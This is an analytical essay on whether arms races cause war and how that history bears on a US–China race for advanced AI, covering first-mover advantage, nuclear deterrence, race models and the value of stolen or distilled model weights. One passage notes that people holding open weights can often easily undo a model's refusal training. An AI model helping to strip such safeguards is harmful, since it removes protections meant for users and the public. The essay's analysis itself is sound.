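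### Do arms races end in war?

In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between great powers to see whether those that followed an arms race were more likely to become wars. He measured arms races by multiplying the two countries' recent rates of military growth, so the result was high only if both had been expanding rapidly at the same time. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

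The result caused a sensation while the United States was debating whether to ratify the SALT II arms treaty, and critics soon attacked it. Wallace had counted the world wars as many separate pairs of fighting countries, so those wars supplied most of his evidence. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, changed the coding and the measure of an arms race and repeated the test on disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. He found that only 25 percent of disputes with a mutual build-up became wars, and that almost 77 percent of the wars had no build-up before them. He concluded that there was no apparent relationship between build-ups and war.

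The 77 percent is weaker evidence against Wallace than it sounds, because about 86 percent of all the disputes in Diehl's sample also had no build-up before them. War was still more common after a build-up in Diehl's counts, but only 12 disputes followed one, so the difference could easily be chance. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried to settle the matter by testing different measures of arms races on different lists of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link every time, and removing the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. The table gives her result with Diehl's measure and a larger set of disputes.

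| | Disputes with an arms race that became wars | Disputes without one that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

All three studies start with disputes, which is a serious problem because they miss any arms race that deterred two countries from getting into one. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison's *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) avoided this by identifying arms races separately from disputes, among pairs of states that were strategic rivals at some point between 1816 and 1993. peacesciencer's data file *Conventional Arms Races During Periods of Rivalry* lists the 71 races they found. The study concluded that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, and found no sign that they deterred anyone.

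This study, the best of the four, makes it hard to believe that arms races generally keep the peace, but it doesn't prove that they cause wars. Rivals who expect to fight have good reason to arm first. Gibler and colleagues tried to account for underlying hostility with a statistical model, but hostility is hard to measure. Glaser's argument makes the problem worse, because a state that faces an aggressor should arm and is also likely to end up at war. Ioannis Nioutsikos, who studies mutual build-ups, thinks the debate has reached a stalemate. In Sample's figures, about three quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars.

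The counts are also limited for nuclear weapons because in them, an arms race means growth in spending or forces. A billion dollars spent on hidden submarines counts the same as a billion spent on missiles that can destroy silos.

### How a build-up can make war less likely

The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito argued in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (1984) that some nuclear build-ups reduce the chance of war and some disarmament increases it. Their full model describes how a missile war unfolds over time, but a simpler calculation illustrates the idea.

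As in Schelling's comparison of small and large missile forces, suppose that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack. If each missile the attacker fires destroys *f* of the victim's, and A has x missiles and B has y, then A needs

x = 100 + fy,

and B needs y = 100 + fx. In Schelling's example *f* is 0.5, so two countries with equal forces need at least 200 missiles each. An arms race from 50 missiles each to 400 would therefore make both countries safer, and a treaty that returned them to 50 would bring the danger back.

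A race in which one country surges ahead is more dangerous than one in which both build at the same pace, even if they end with the same forces. If A reaches 400 missiles while B has only 150, A can destroy all of B's missiles with 300 of its own. B is in danger until it narrows the gap, but it doesn't have to match A, since 300 missiles are enough to deter a rival with 400.

This calculation also fits neatly into Richardson's equations. If each country builds towards the number of missiles it needs to deter the other, *f* takes the place of *k*/*a*. The race settles if *f* is less than 1, and with *f* at 0.5 it settles at 200 missiles each, which is also the smallest equal number that makes both countries safe. (Intriligator had himself derived equations of Richardson's type from the strategies of a nuclear war in 1975.)

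Intriligator and Brito's conclusions depend on their assumptions about when governments attack. *Arms Races and War Initiation*, a critique of their model, questions those assumptions and their picture of nuclear war. It develops two sets of alternatives, and in most of them arms races are unlikely to produce a stable peace. The effects of disarmament are more complicated. The simple calculation also leaves out accidents, which become more likely as countries keep more weapons ready to fire, and the hostility that a build-up may cause.

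The history of the Cold War fits their argument reasonably well. The worst crises over Berlin and Cuba came while the Soviet Union's long-range force was still small and vulnerable. Soviet leaders had much less to fear from a first strike once they had built a large force. But relations over Berlin also improved for other reasons, so the timing is weak evidence.

Brito and Intriligator later made a different argument about technologies with increasing returns, where each additional unit of effort brings more advantage than the last. As Smith describes it, such a race may settle at more than one level of arms, so an agreement could move both countries from a high level to a low one, where they would stay. Increasing returns also favour whoever is ahead, which gives weaker competitors a reason to try another technology instead of competing directly.

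### Submarines, warheads and interceptors

Missile submarines are the clearest case of states building more weapons while crises grew safer. Between 1959 and 1967 the United States put 41 of them into service, each with 16 missiles, and the Soviet Union followed with a large fleet of its own. Neither side could find most of the other's submarines at sea, so *f* was close to zero for this part of their forces. Acton notes that until the last years of the Cold War the missiles were also too inaccurate to threaten an adversary's strategic forces, which made the submarines especially stabilizing.

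Submarines may also reduce building in the long run. With *f* at zero, a country needs 100 missiles whether its rival has 200 or 2,000, so it doesn't need to match each missile its rival adds. The superpowers kept building anyway, and survivability alone doesn't explain why.

Putting several warheads on one missile worsened both kinds of stability. With ten warheads on each missile and two aimed at each silo, *f* rises from 0.5 to 5. Equal numbers of such missiles can't make both sides safe, however many they build, so if each side keeps trying to build enough, the race never ends. The United States began deploying Minuteman missiles with three warheads in 1970. By the end of the decade it had roughly four times as many missile warheads as at the start, on almost the same number of missiles. The Soviet Union put up to ten warheads on some of its own missiles. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's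 national security adviser when the deployment began, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

This was less dangerous than it looks from the arithmetic, because even a perfect strike on the silos would not have destroyed the superpowers' submarines at sea. The danger was greatest for the Soviet Union, which kept a larger share of its warheads on land.

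Missile defence can favour whoever strikes first, and it also gives the other side a reason to build more missiles. In the earlier case, *f* is 0.5 and both countries have 200 missiles. If each country adds 100 perfect interceptors, the other needs 200 of its missiles to survive a first strike, up from 100, and the race settles at 400 missiles each instead of 200. If each country instead builds one interceptor for every two of its rival's missiles, each needs 200 more missiles than the other, so both keep building until they run out of money.

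This was the logic of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Both governments left themselves open to retaliation, which reduced the advantage of striking first and removed one reason to build more missiles.

The treaty did less to slow the arms race than to keep crises stable. The United States had developed missiles with multiple warheads partly to overwhelm Soviet defences, but kept deploying them after the treaty limited those defences. An agreement signed on the same day froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Acton credits the treaty with a positive but modest contribution to stability, which seems about right. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. When President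 Putin announced several new nuclear weapons in 2018, he presented them as a response to American missile defences.

Very deep cuts could have the opposite effect from submarines, reducing building but making crises more dangerous. Britain keeps four missile submarines so that it can always have one at sea, since the others may be in repair, in training or preparing to leave. A country that cut its fleet from four to two would sometimes have none at sea. Even if it always had one on patrol, a rival would have to find only that one. If the rival has an independent 10 percent chance of finding each submarine, its chance of finding all five in a force of five is 1 in 100,000.

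Small forces also make cheating more valuable. Fifty hidden warheads would hardly matter if both countries had 1,500, but they would double the arsenal of a country that was supposed to have 50. A few dozen interceptors would likewise matter much more against 50 warheads than against 1,500. A treaty might therefore stop an arms race for some years but leave both governments with a good reason to restart it in the first serious crisis. This is a reason to choose carefully which weapons to cut and how to verify the cuts, but only a weak reason to oppose cutting arsenals of several thousand warheads, most of which add little to a submarine force that can already retaliate.

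### One problem on two timescales

Acton argues that crisis instability and arms-race instability are one phenomenon. A government that fears a nuclear attack in a crisis can use its weapons or put them on alert within minutes or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over several years. On this view, striking first and starting an arms race are both responses to vulnerability, and they differ mainly in how much time the government has.

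His best example is the Soviet Union in 1962. Nikita Khrushchev had been content with a limited force of long-range weapons. Early that year he learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the previous summer's Berlin crisis. This seems to have been part of the reason he sent two existing types of medium-range missile to Cuba. When the Americans found them, the Soviet Union put its nuclear forces on alert, according to declassified Pentagon documents. Concern about the survival of its forces contributed to both the deployment and the alert, and within about a year it had also helped to persuade Khrushchev to authorize a major build-up of long-range weapons.

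The missile arithmetic also supports Acton. If governments build only to make sure that enough of their weapons survive, *f* determines both whether the race settles and whether any level of forces leaves both sides safe. Submarines fit this argument, because the superpowers removed the vulnerability through the building of the 1960s and then had one less reason to build. They look like an exception because people compare that building with the safer crises that came afterwards.

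But governments build for other reasons too. The Soviet Union kept enlarging its forces in the 1970s, long after it could be sure of retaliating. David Yost, an American scholar of nuclear strategy, took this as evidence against the whole idea of arms-race stability. Acton replies that the Soviet Union needed a survivable force before it would stop building, but that having one didn't guarantee it would stop. He thinks a fairer test is whether states with vulnerable forces start building.

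The record is mixed by that test. The Soviet Union did start building, and every nuclear-armed state has bought mobile missiles, missile submarines or both, probably in large part because they are hard to destroy. But for decades China had only about twenty missiles that could reach the continental United States, most or all in fixed positions, and it was slow to add more. Acton thought in 2013 that concern about its missiles' survival might be an important reason for the Chinese build-up then under way, but he warned that outsiders could not tell how much of it was driven by strategy and how much by bureaucracy. Vulnerability evidently makes a build-up more likely, but not automatic or quick.

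Part of Acton's argument is also true by definition, because his narrow definition of arms-race stability excludes building to win a long war, to bargain from strength or to match a rival's prestige, even if the rival responds in kind. Before 1914, Britain's rule was to keep a navy as large as the next two combined. The rule led Britain to build a great deal in response to other countries, and its main purpose was to control the sea in wartime, whoever fired first. Under the looser definition, Acton explains one important cause of arms races but omits several others. Karpavičiūtė makes a stronger claim than Acton's argument needs when she says that first-strike, crisis and arms-race stability "cannot be addressed in isolation". Separating them is often useful, because a measure can help with one and do nothing for another.

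If Acton's account applied fully to AI, governments would be building it mainly because they feared that a rival could use its models to disarm them, and the effect of leaks would be simpler to judge. A stolen model that helped the trailing side protect its missiles or computer networks would make a crisis safer and give that side less reason to build. A model that helped it find the leader's submarines would make a crisis more dangerous and give the leader a reason to build more.

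Much spending on AI has other motives, including profit, economic growth and general military strength. To the extent that those motives matter, a leak could make a lead less worth paying for without changing the temptation to strike first. A leak could also make it harder to sort cases by timescale, as Acton does with his examples. A submarine takes years to build, but someone who already has the computers to run a stolen model might put it to use within days or weeks, while a crisis is still going on.

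## What would a state gain by being first in AI?

How hard a government will try to lead in AI depends on what it expects to gain by being first, and "first" can mean at least four things. A state might be the first to build a capability, such as an AI system that can break into almost any computer network. It might be the first to spread AI through its army and economy, or the first to use AI against a rival's forces. It might also be the first to attack a rival's AI programme, which it could do with ordinary missiles or hackers, without advanced AI of its own.

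Building a weapon first, using it well and striking first are different advantages, and a state can have one without the others. Britain built the first tanks and sent them into battle in 1916. By 1940 Britain and France together had more tanks than Germany, but Germany had fitted its tanks with radios and grouped them in divisions that moved together, and it defeated France in six weeks. In 1967 the Israeli air force won by striking first, while Egypt's aircraft were still on the ground.

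| First to... | What the state gains | What this mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| build a capability | a lead, for as long as it lasts | arms-race stability |
| spread it through the army and economy | more wealth and more effective weapons | arms-race stability, over years |
| use it against the rival's forces | less damage than if the rival had struck first | crisis stability |
| attack the rival's AI programme | delay or destruction of the programme | the motive for prevention |

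A state that builds or spreads AI first gains a first-mover advantage, which gives rivals a reason to hurry. A state can gain a first-strike advantage by using AI against the other side's forces, for example to locate submarines that could otherwise retaliate. An attack on an AI programme is normally preventive, because the attacker fears what the programme will produce in a year or two. Such an attack would become a problem of crisis stability only if both countries' programmes were easy to destroy and each government expected the other to strike soon.

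### The case for a decisive advantage

Many people who want their country to race believe that whoever builds the most advanced AI first will be able to dominate everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as an advantage large enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). The AI in question is usually either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent people at every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them.

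Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he notes that the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31, in a ground war that lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead, and Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000. The coalition's guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust were better than Iraq's technology but not miraculous. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that a lead of a few months might be enough if AI progress became explosive, and that the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents.

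The Gulf War is a weak precedent for that last claim, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition also won with thousands of weapons that it had spent years buying and learning to use, so the war is better evidence for the value of adopting a technology widely than of inventing it first.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) explain how a small lead might become a large one. Suppose a country runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, the country would get through a decade of AI development in a year. A three-month lead over a rival would then equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

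They distinguish two advantages a state could gain. With "subnuclear dominance", it could subdue its rivals, for example with much better drones or a cyberweapon that wrecked their infrastructure, but the rivals' nuclear weapons would still work. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps because its AI could track submarines through the ocean, find every mobile missile launcher or shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike. Only a strategic monopoly would give the leader a nuclear first-strike advantage.

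*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes a race to superintelligence, but identifies two assumptions that supporters of a race have to make. The first is that superintelligence would bring a very rapid leap in military capability. If the improvement were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep up, or see what was coming and interfere. The second is that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence, because the leader can't impose its will on a state that can still destroy its cities. A sudden leap that left other states able to retaliate would give the leader, at most, dominance below the nuclear level, and slow progress towards a disarming strike would give those states time to hide their weapons better.

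### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

James Fearon doubts that AI will defeat nuclear deterrence. In his essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that a state with AGI could escape retaliation only by destroying the other side's weapons before they were launched or by building a nearly perfect defence.

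A disarming strike would have to hit every submarine, mobile launcher, dispersed bomber and buried cache at about the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the strike. If it takes 1,000 steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, and failures are independent, the chance that every step works is 37 percent. AI might improve the plan, but without a real test, a leader would have little idea how far to trust the AI's estimate of success.

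The other side would also respond, and it has many cheap options. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, build decoys and choose its moves by flipping coins, which even a superintelligence could not predict. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, a suggestion that Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. A state that faced a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. No missile shield would stop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range that Putin announced in 2018.

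Nuclear weapons also make economic size matter less. North Korea's economy is tiny and the United States has thousands more warheads, but an American invasion would still be extremely dangerous. Fearon argues that conflicts between major powers used to be like wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, but that conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win.

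Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh expect much more of superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes them as saying it would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Fearon answers that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, there is not much left to discuss. An AI that could control the minds of foreign leaders would defeat nuclear deterrence. But racing for such an AI would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

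Fearon is persuasive about calculated strikes. His argument is less reassuring about the period before the countermeasures are ready, since AI might improve much faster than a state can build them. Some of the countermeasures are also dangerous. Bombs hidden in foreign cities might go off by accident, and nobody can call back a missile that needs no contact after launch.

AI could also make a crisis more dangerous without making a disarming strike reliable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for the decision to strike. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, V the value of success, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of mounting it. The strike breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, or

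V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If D is 100 and I is 10, a strike with a 10 percent chance of success (π) is worth trying only if the prize (V) is at least 1,000. At 50 percent the prize must be at least 120, and at 90 percent about 22. The formula assumes that waiting is safe. In a crisis where the enemy may be about to strike, a successful first strike also prevents that attack, so V is higher just when a better π would be most tempting. Fearon, too, thinks that mutual fear in an intense crisis is more likely to lead to disaster than a premeditated strike is.

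He guesses that AI will favour the defender in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can detect them. If both sides can hack each other's systems, neither will be sure that a complicated attack would work, which might make both more cautious. But if only one side could blind the other's command network, it would have a large advantage in attacking, at least for a while.

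The dispute also matters for attacks on AI programmes, because it affects how much a lagging state expects to lose if peace continues. Under the earlier threshold for striking, a state has a motive for preventive attack when *w*, its expected loss from continued peace, is greater than *a*, its loss from striking first. If Fearon is right, *w* is fairly small for a nuclear-armed laggard. If Aschenbrenner is right, *w* might be the loss of its independence, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that such a state could consider a risk of nuclear war worth taking. Katzke and Futerman think that China or Russia might attack American data centres and chip factories to stop a superintelligence project. They call such an attack "preemptive" because it would happen before the system was finished, though it would normally be called preventive.

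Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, do describe such sabotage as preventive, and note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, stresses that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more here than its real capabilities. Fearon's argument can therefore prevent such an attack only if the government that is falling behind believes it.

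### From a better model to a stronger army

A breakthrough is of limited military use until an army adopts it on a large scale. Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021) compares AI with electricity, which changed armies in many ways but slowly. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize it, the history of such general-purpose technologies makes it unlikely that a state could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance, because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons.

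Fearon gives the example of an AGI that works out how to make drone swarms fight very well. Somebody still has to build the factories and settle thousands of small questions about production, training and command, and people and departments will disagree about them. He suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry much more efficient, and that this will depend at least as much on the quality of its government as on that of its AI.

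Superintelligence might also speed up the factories, though robots and machine tools take time to build too. The argument is weakest for cyberweapons, because a state can copy software onto as many computers as it has. A state that was first to automate hacking might therefore gain a real advantage in weeks, without the manufacturing delay that would follow the design of a better drone.

Slow diffusion also doesn't guarantee that everyone will catch up. RAND has proposed that a country could gain a "decisive economic advantage" if it takes an early lead in AGI, puts the technology to work, reinvests the gains and pulls further ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay about the RAND report, argues that catching up in capabilities is different from catching up economically. It responds to the many people who concluded that rivals would always catch up after the Chinese company DeepSeek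 released R1 in January 2025, a model that seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Two countries might have equally good models while one had ten times as many computers to run them on. The country losing such a race would probably notice years in advance, which would leave more time for diplomacy but also for considering a preventive attack.

### How far ahead is far enough?

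Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether being first is what matters. They imagine numbering AI systems by capability level, and find it at least as plausible that no single step is decisive. A state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. People who want to race seem to assume instead that at some level the leader can dominate everyone below it, even a rival one level behind.

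The size of the lead needed for domination would greatly affect the race. If domination requires a lead of 24 months, a country that is six months ahead gains nothing decisive by extending its lead to nine, and its rival doesn't have to win, only to stay within two years. If any lead is enough, each month is vital to both countries.

The American nuclear monopoly is a useful comparison. It lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and it gave the United States nothing like world domination. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, the United States had only about 50 atomic bombs. Even a four-year lead was too short for it to build a large arsenal.

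Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons a large lead in AI may also be hard to get. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, since a laggard can learn from the leader's models by distillation. It may also be able to steal the weights, and if desperate enough, it can sabotage the leader's work. Leads so far have usually been a matter of months.

The objection predates the current race. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote for AI Impacts in 2019, disputes the common view that nobody will get far enough ahead because progress will be continuous and shared among many projects through trade and technology theft. The main difficulty is that the significance of a lead in months depends on the speed of progress. If AI begins to automate its own development, a three-month lead could grow from one capability level to ten.

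Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and that no state would have the advantage if that happened. That is a good reason not to race, but it doesn't show that a rival would be safe if the leader kept control. Their argument about the size of the lead is the most useful objection to racing, because it holds even if Fearon is wrong about nuclear weapons. That argument becomes much weaker if progress speeds up a lot and the laggard can't copy the leader's work in time.

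### A race that both sides might lose

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which the winner may lose control of its AI, with ruinous results for both sides. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

In the model, two states, the Frontrunner and the Laggard, each choose whether to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C if there is a catastrophe, which has a 15 percent chance of happening if the winner raced and no chance if it paused. The 15 percent is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster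 this severe.

The capability gap, Δ, combines computing power, research progress and wealth. If both states make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where σ measures uncertainty. When σ is small, even a slight lead makes victory almost certain. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B is 0.15/σ.

Suppose two equal states face a winner-takes-all race (W = 1), with σ = 0.1 and C = 1. If both pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.50. If both race, each has an expected payoff of about 0.28. If only one races, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 percent, and its expected payoff is 0.57, while the other's is 0.06. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, although both would be better off pausing.

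A higher cost of catastrophe changes this. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state will pause if its rival pauses, provided that

C ≥ Q × W(1 − e^(−B))/0.15 − 1,

and it will pause even if its rival races, provided that

C ≥ Q × 0.85W(e^B − 1)/0.15 − 1.

For two equal states, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Comparing them for both states gives four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both race. In Trust, each state will make the same choice it expects the other to make. In Subversion, the Frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the Laggard races because this is its only real chance of winning. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table applies the formulas to two equal states and to a pair with a gap of 0.2, where the Frontrunner has an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice.

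| Cost of catastrophe, C | Equal states | Clear Frontrunner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

Roussel and colleagues use "Preemption" in much the same way as economists who study research competition, who say that a firm pre-empts its competitor when it gets to an invention first. The states in this model can only hurry or be careful. Neither can attack the other, and neither has any weapons or data centres to destroy. Preemption here is a severe case of arms-race instability. Two states could be caught in it even if each had submarines that the other couldn't find, so that neither had any reason to strike first in a crisis. Hiding more submarines wouldn't get them out of it, but a smaller winner's advantage might. Between equal states, if W falls from 1 to 0.3, Preemption disappears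 however small C is.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also applies the word to a race for AGI. It contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, in which waiting is safe as long as both sides can retaliate. It assumes that the winner of the race dominates completely and the loser has no second strike, an assumption that Fearon rejects.

The four-worlds model supports a ban on superintelligence less well than the paper suggests. If both states pause in the model, one of them still wins by building superintelligence safely. "Pausing" therefore means developing superintelligence carefully, and the model doesn't show that states would agree not to develop it. The paper also describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the model one state always builds it, so σ affects only which state does.

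Roussel and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their model, which is that the race ends as soon as one state succeeds. The model therefore leaves out a loser that later builds its own superintelligence or steals the winner's. Theft might reduce W, which makes racing less attractive, but it might also reduce Δ. With C at 5, closing the gap between a clear Frontrunner and its rival would move them from Safe Harmony to Trust, where fear of each other could start a race.

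### Could faster progress make rivals calmer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, in the same collection as Fearon, that the most dangerous period is the long wait before AGI. Governments can count missiles, but they can't easily tell how good a rival's AI is or what it is for, so they may assume the worst. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers knew little about each other's capabilities and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster and more open race would shorten this period. AGI might then help governments predict how an adversary would interpret a blockade or a sanction, and so avoid wars that neither side wants.

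Kreps assumes that governments can see roughly how well their rivals' models perform and how much computing power went into them. She admits that a state that reveals this while its rival hides it may be at a disadvantage. Much of the benefit she describes comes from openness, which speed could easily reduce if governments came to regard their best models as military secrets. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the collection, thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries neglect safety and security when they hurry. They also disagree about timing. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is closer to the truth, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments do.

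Better information can also encourage racing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states with C at 1 are in Preemption when σ is 0.1 but in Trust when it is 0.2, because they have less reason to hurry when they are less certain that hurrying will win the race. Kreps is mainly concerned with misjudgements that lead to crises, so she could be right about those even if she is wrong about the race.

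Her own historical example is mixed. By the autumn of 1961, American satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, and in October a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described how far ahead the United States was. Both governments now had a much clearer picture of the balance, but many historians think the exposure of Soviet weakness gave Khrushchev another reason to send missiles to Cuba.

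## What does a stolen or leaked model give the rival?

Being first in AI is worth much less if the other side can copy the result, and how much less depends on what it copies. A spy who steals a model's weights gives his government a working system, but if he steals only notes on how a laboratory trains its models, his government may need a year and thousands of chips to build one.

### What each kind of leak passes on

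| | What the rival gets | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | the whole model, as it was on the day of the theft | the methods for building the next model, and chips |
| Distillation | part of the model's ability, mainly in the skills the rival asked about | the rest of its ability, and chips |
| Theft of research methods | better or cheaper ways to train models | a model, until it has trained one |
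| Open release | the whole model, at the same time as everyone else | any advantage over other users, and chips |

A thief of model weights gets much the same thing as someone who downloads an open-weight model, though open release isn't leakage, because the developer has chosen to publish the weights. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it privately and adapt it, and the developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can often undo this training easily.

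NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 case of distillation. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do.

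The stronger model can also clean the rival's training data or grade the weaker model's work, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. Grading matters most for difficult tasks, because only a capable model can judge whether another one has rewritten a large program without breaking it. All this runs on American chips, which leaves the Chinese developer's own chips free. But distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, whereas a thief might take the weights of an unreleased model.

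Stolen research methods take longer to use than a stolen model but may be more valuable in the long run. If a stolen technique halves the computing power needed to train a model, the thief gets that saving on every model it trains until the time it would have discovered the technique itself.

### Weights get old, and they need chips

Stolen weights give the rival one model, but not the data and code that produced it or the experience of the people who are already training its successor. The rival can train the stolen model further, distil from it without limit and use it to help with research. But it will fall behind again unless it can improve its models as fast as the leader does.

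Rivals can quickly lose interest in an old model when a new one comes out. CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A rival that had stolen the old model's weights would have to steal again to get the new model.

Running a stolen model on a small scale is fairly easy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs about eight chips, which any government could obtain. But a government that wanted millions of AI workers would need roughly as many chips as the leader. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, which estimated that the United States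 had about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14 percent. If both countries used all of it to run the same model, the United States could run about five times as many copies. The difference between companies can be even larger. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

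### Ord's case that stolen weights are losing value

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the cost of running models could make their weights much less worth stealing. Running a trained model is called inference, and newer models can give better answers if they do more of it on each question. Ord supposes that the computing power used in training levels off at about the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while the inference used on each task grows a hundredfold. A rival that stole the model would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, which falls about fourfold every year as chips and algorithms improve. It would still have to pay for inference, and if it used the model as widely as people use the leading ones, this would cost far more than the training it had avoided.

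Ord offers a rule of thumb for the trade-off, in powers of ten:

effective training = actual pre-training + 0.7 × inference.

Multiplying inference compute by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying the compute for pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, by five. If a thief can run only a tenth as much inference per task as the leader, the stolen model will therefore perform about as well as one with a fifth of the pre-training. Developers increased pre-training compute about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, so at that pace the thief would be about a year behind. The rule is rough, because extra inference helps much more with mathematics and programming than with many other tasks.

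Later evidence is mixed. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 (2025) took about 24 times as much computing power to train as GPT-4, and OpenAI's GPT-5 about three times as much, though it calls both figures speculative. By that estimate, a thief of Grok 4's weights would have saved much more money than Ord assumed.

Ord also points out that laboratories might use the extra inference during training. A laboratory can let a model work on problems for a long time, keep the best answers and train a new model to reach them quickly. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go in roughly this way. The new weights then contain the results of the long computation, and a thief who steals them gets those results without paying for it.

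And for some purposes inference costs very little. AISI tests models on a simulated attack on a corporate network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt using 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so a thousand attempts would cost about $85,000. Inference is also easy to divide between data centres, as Ord notes, so a thief wouldn't need one enormous site.

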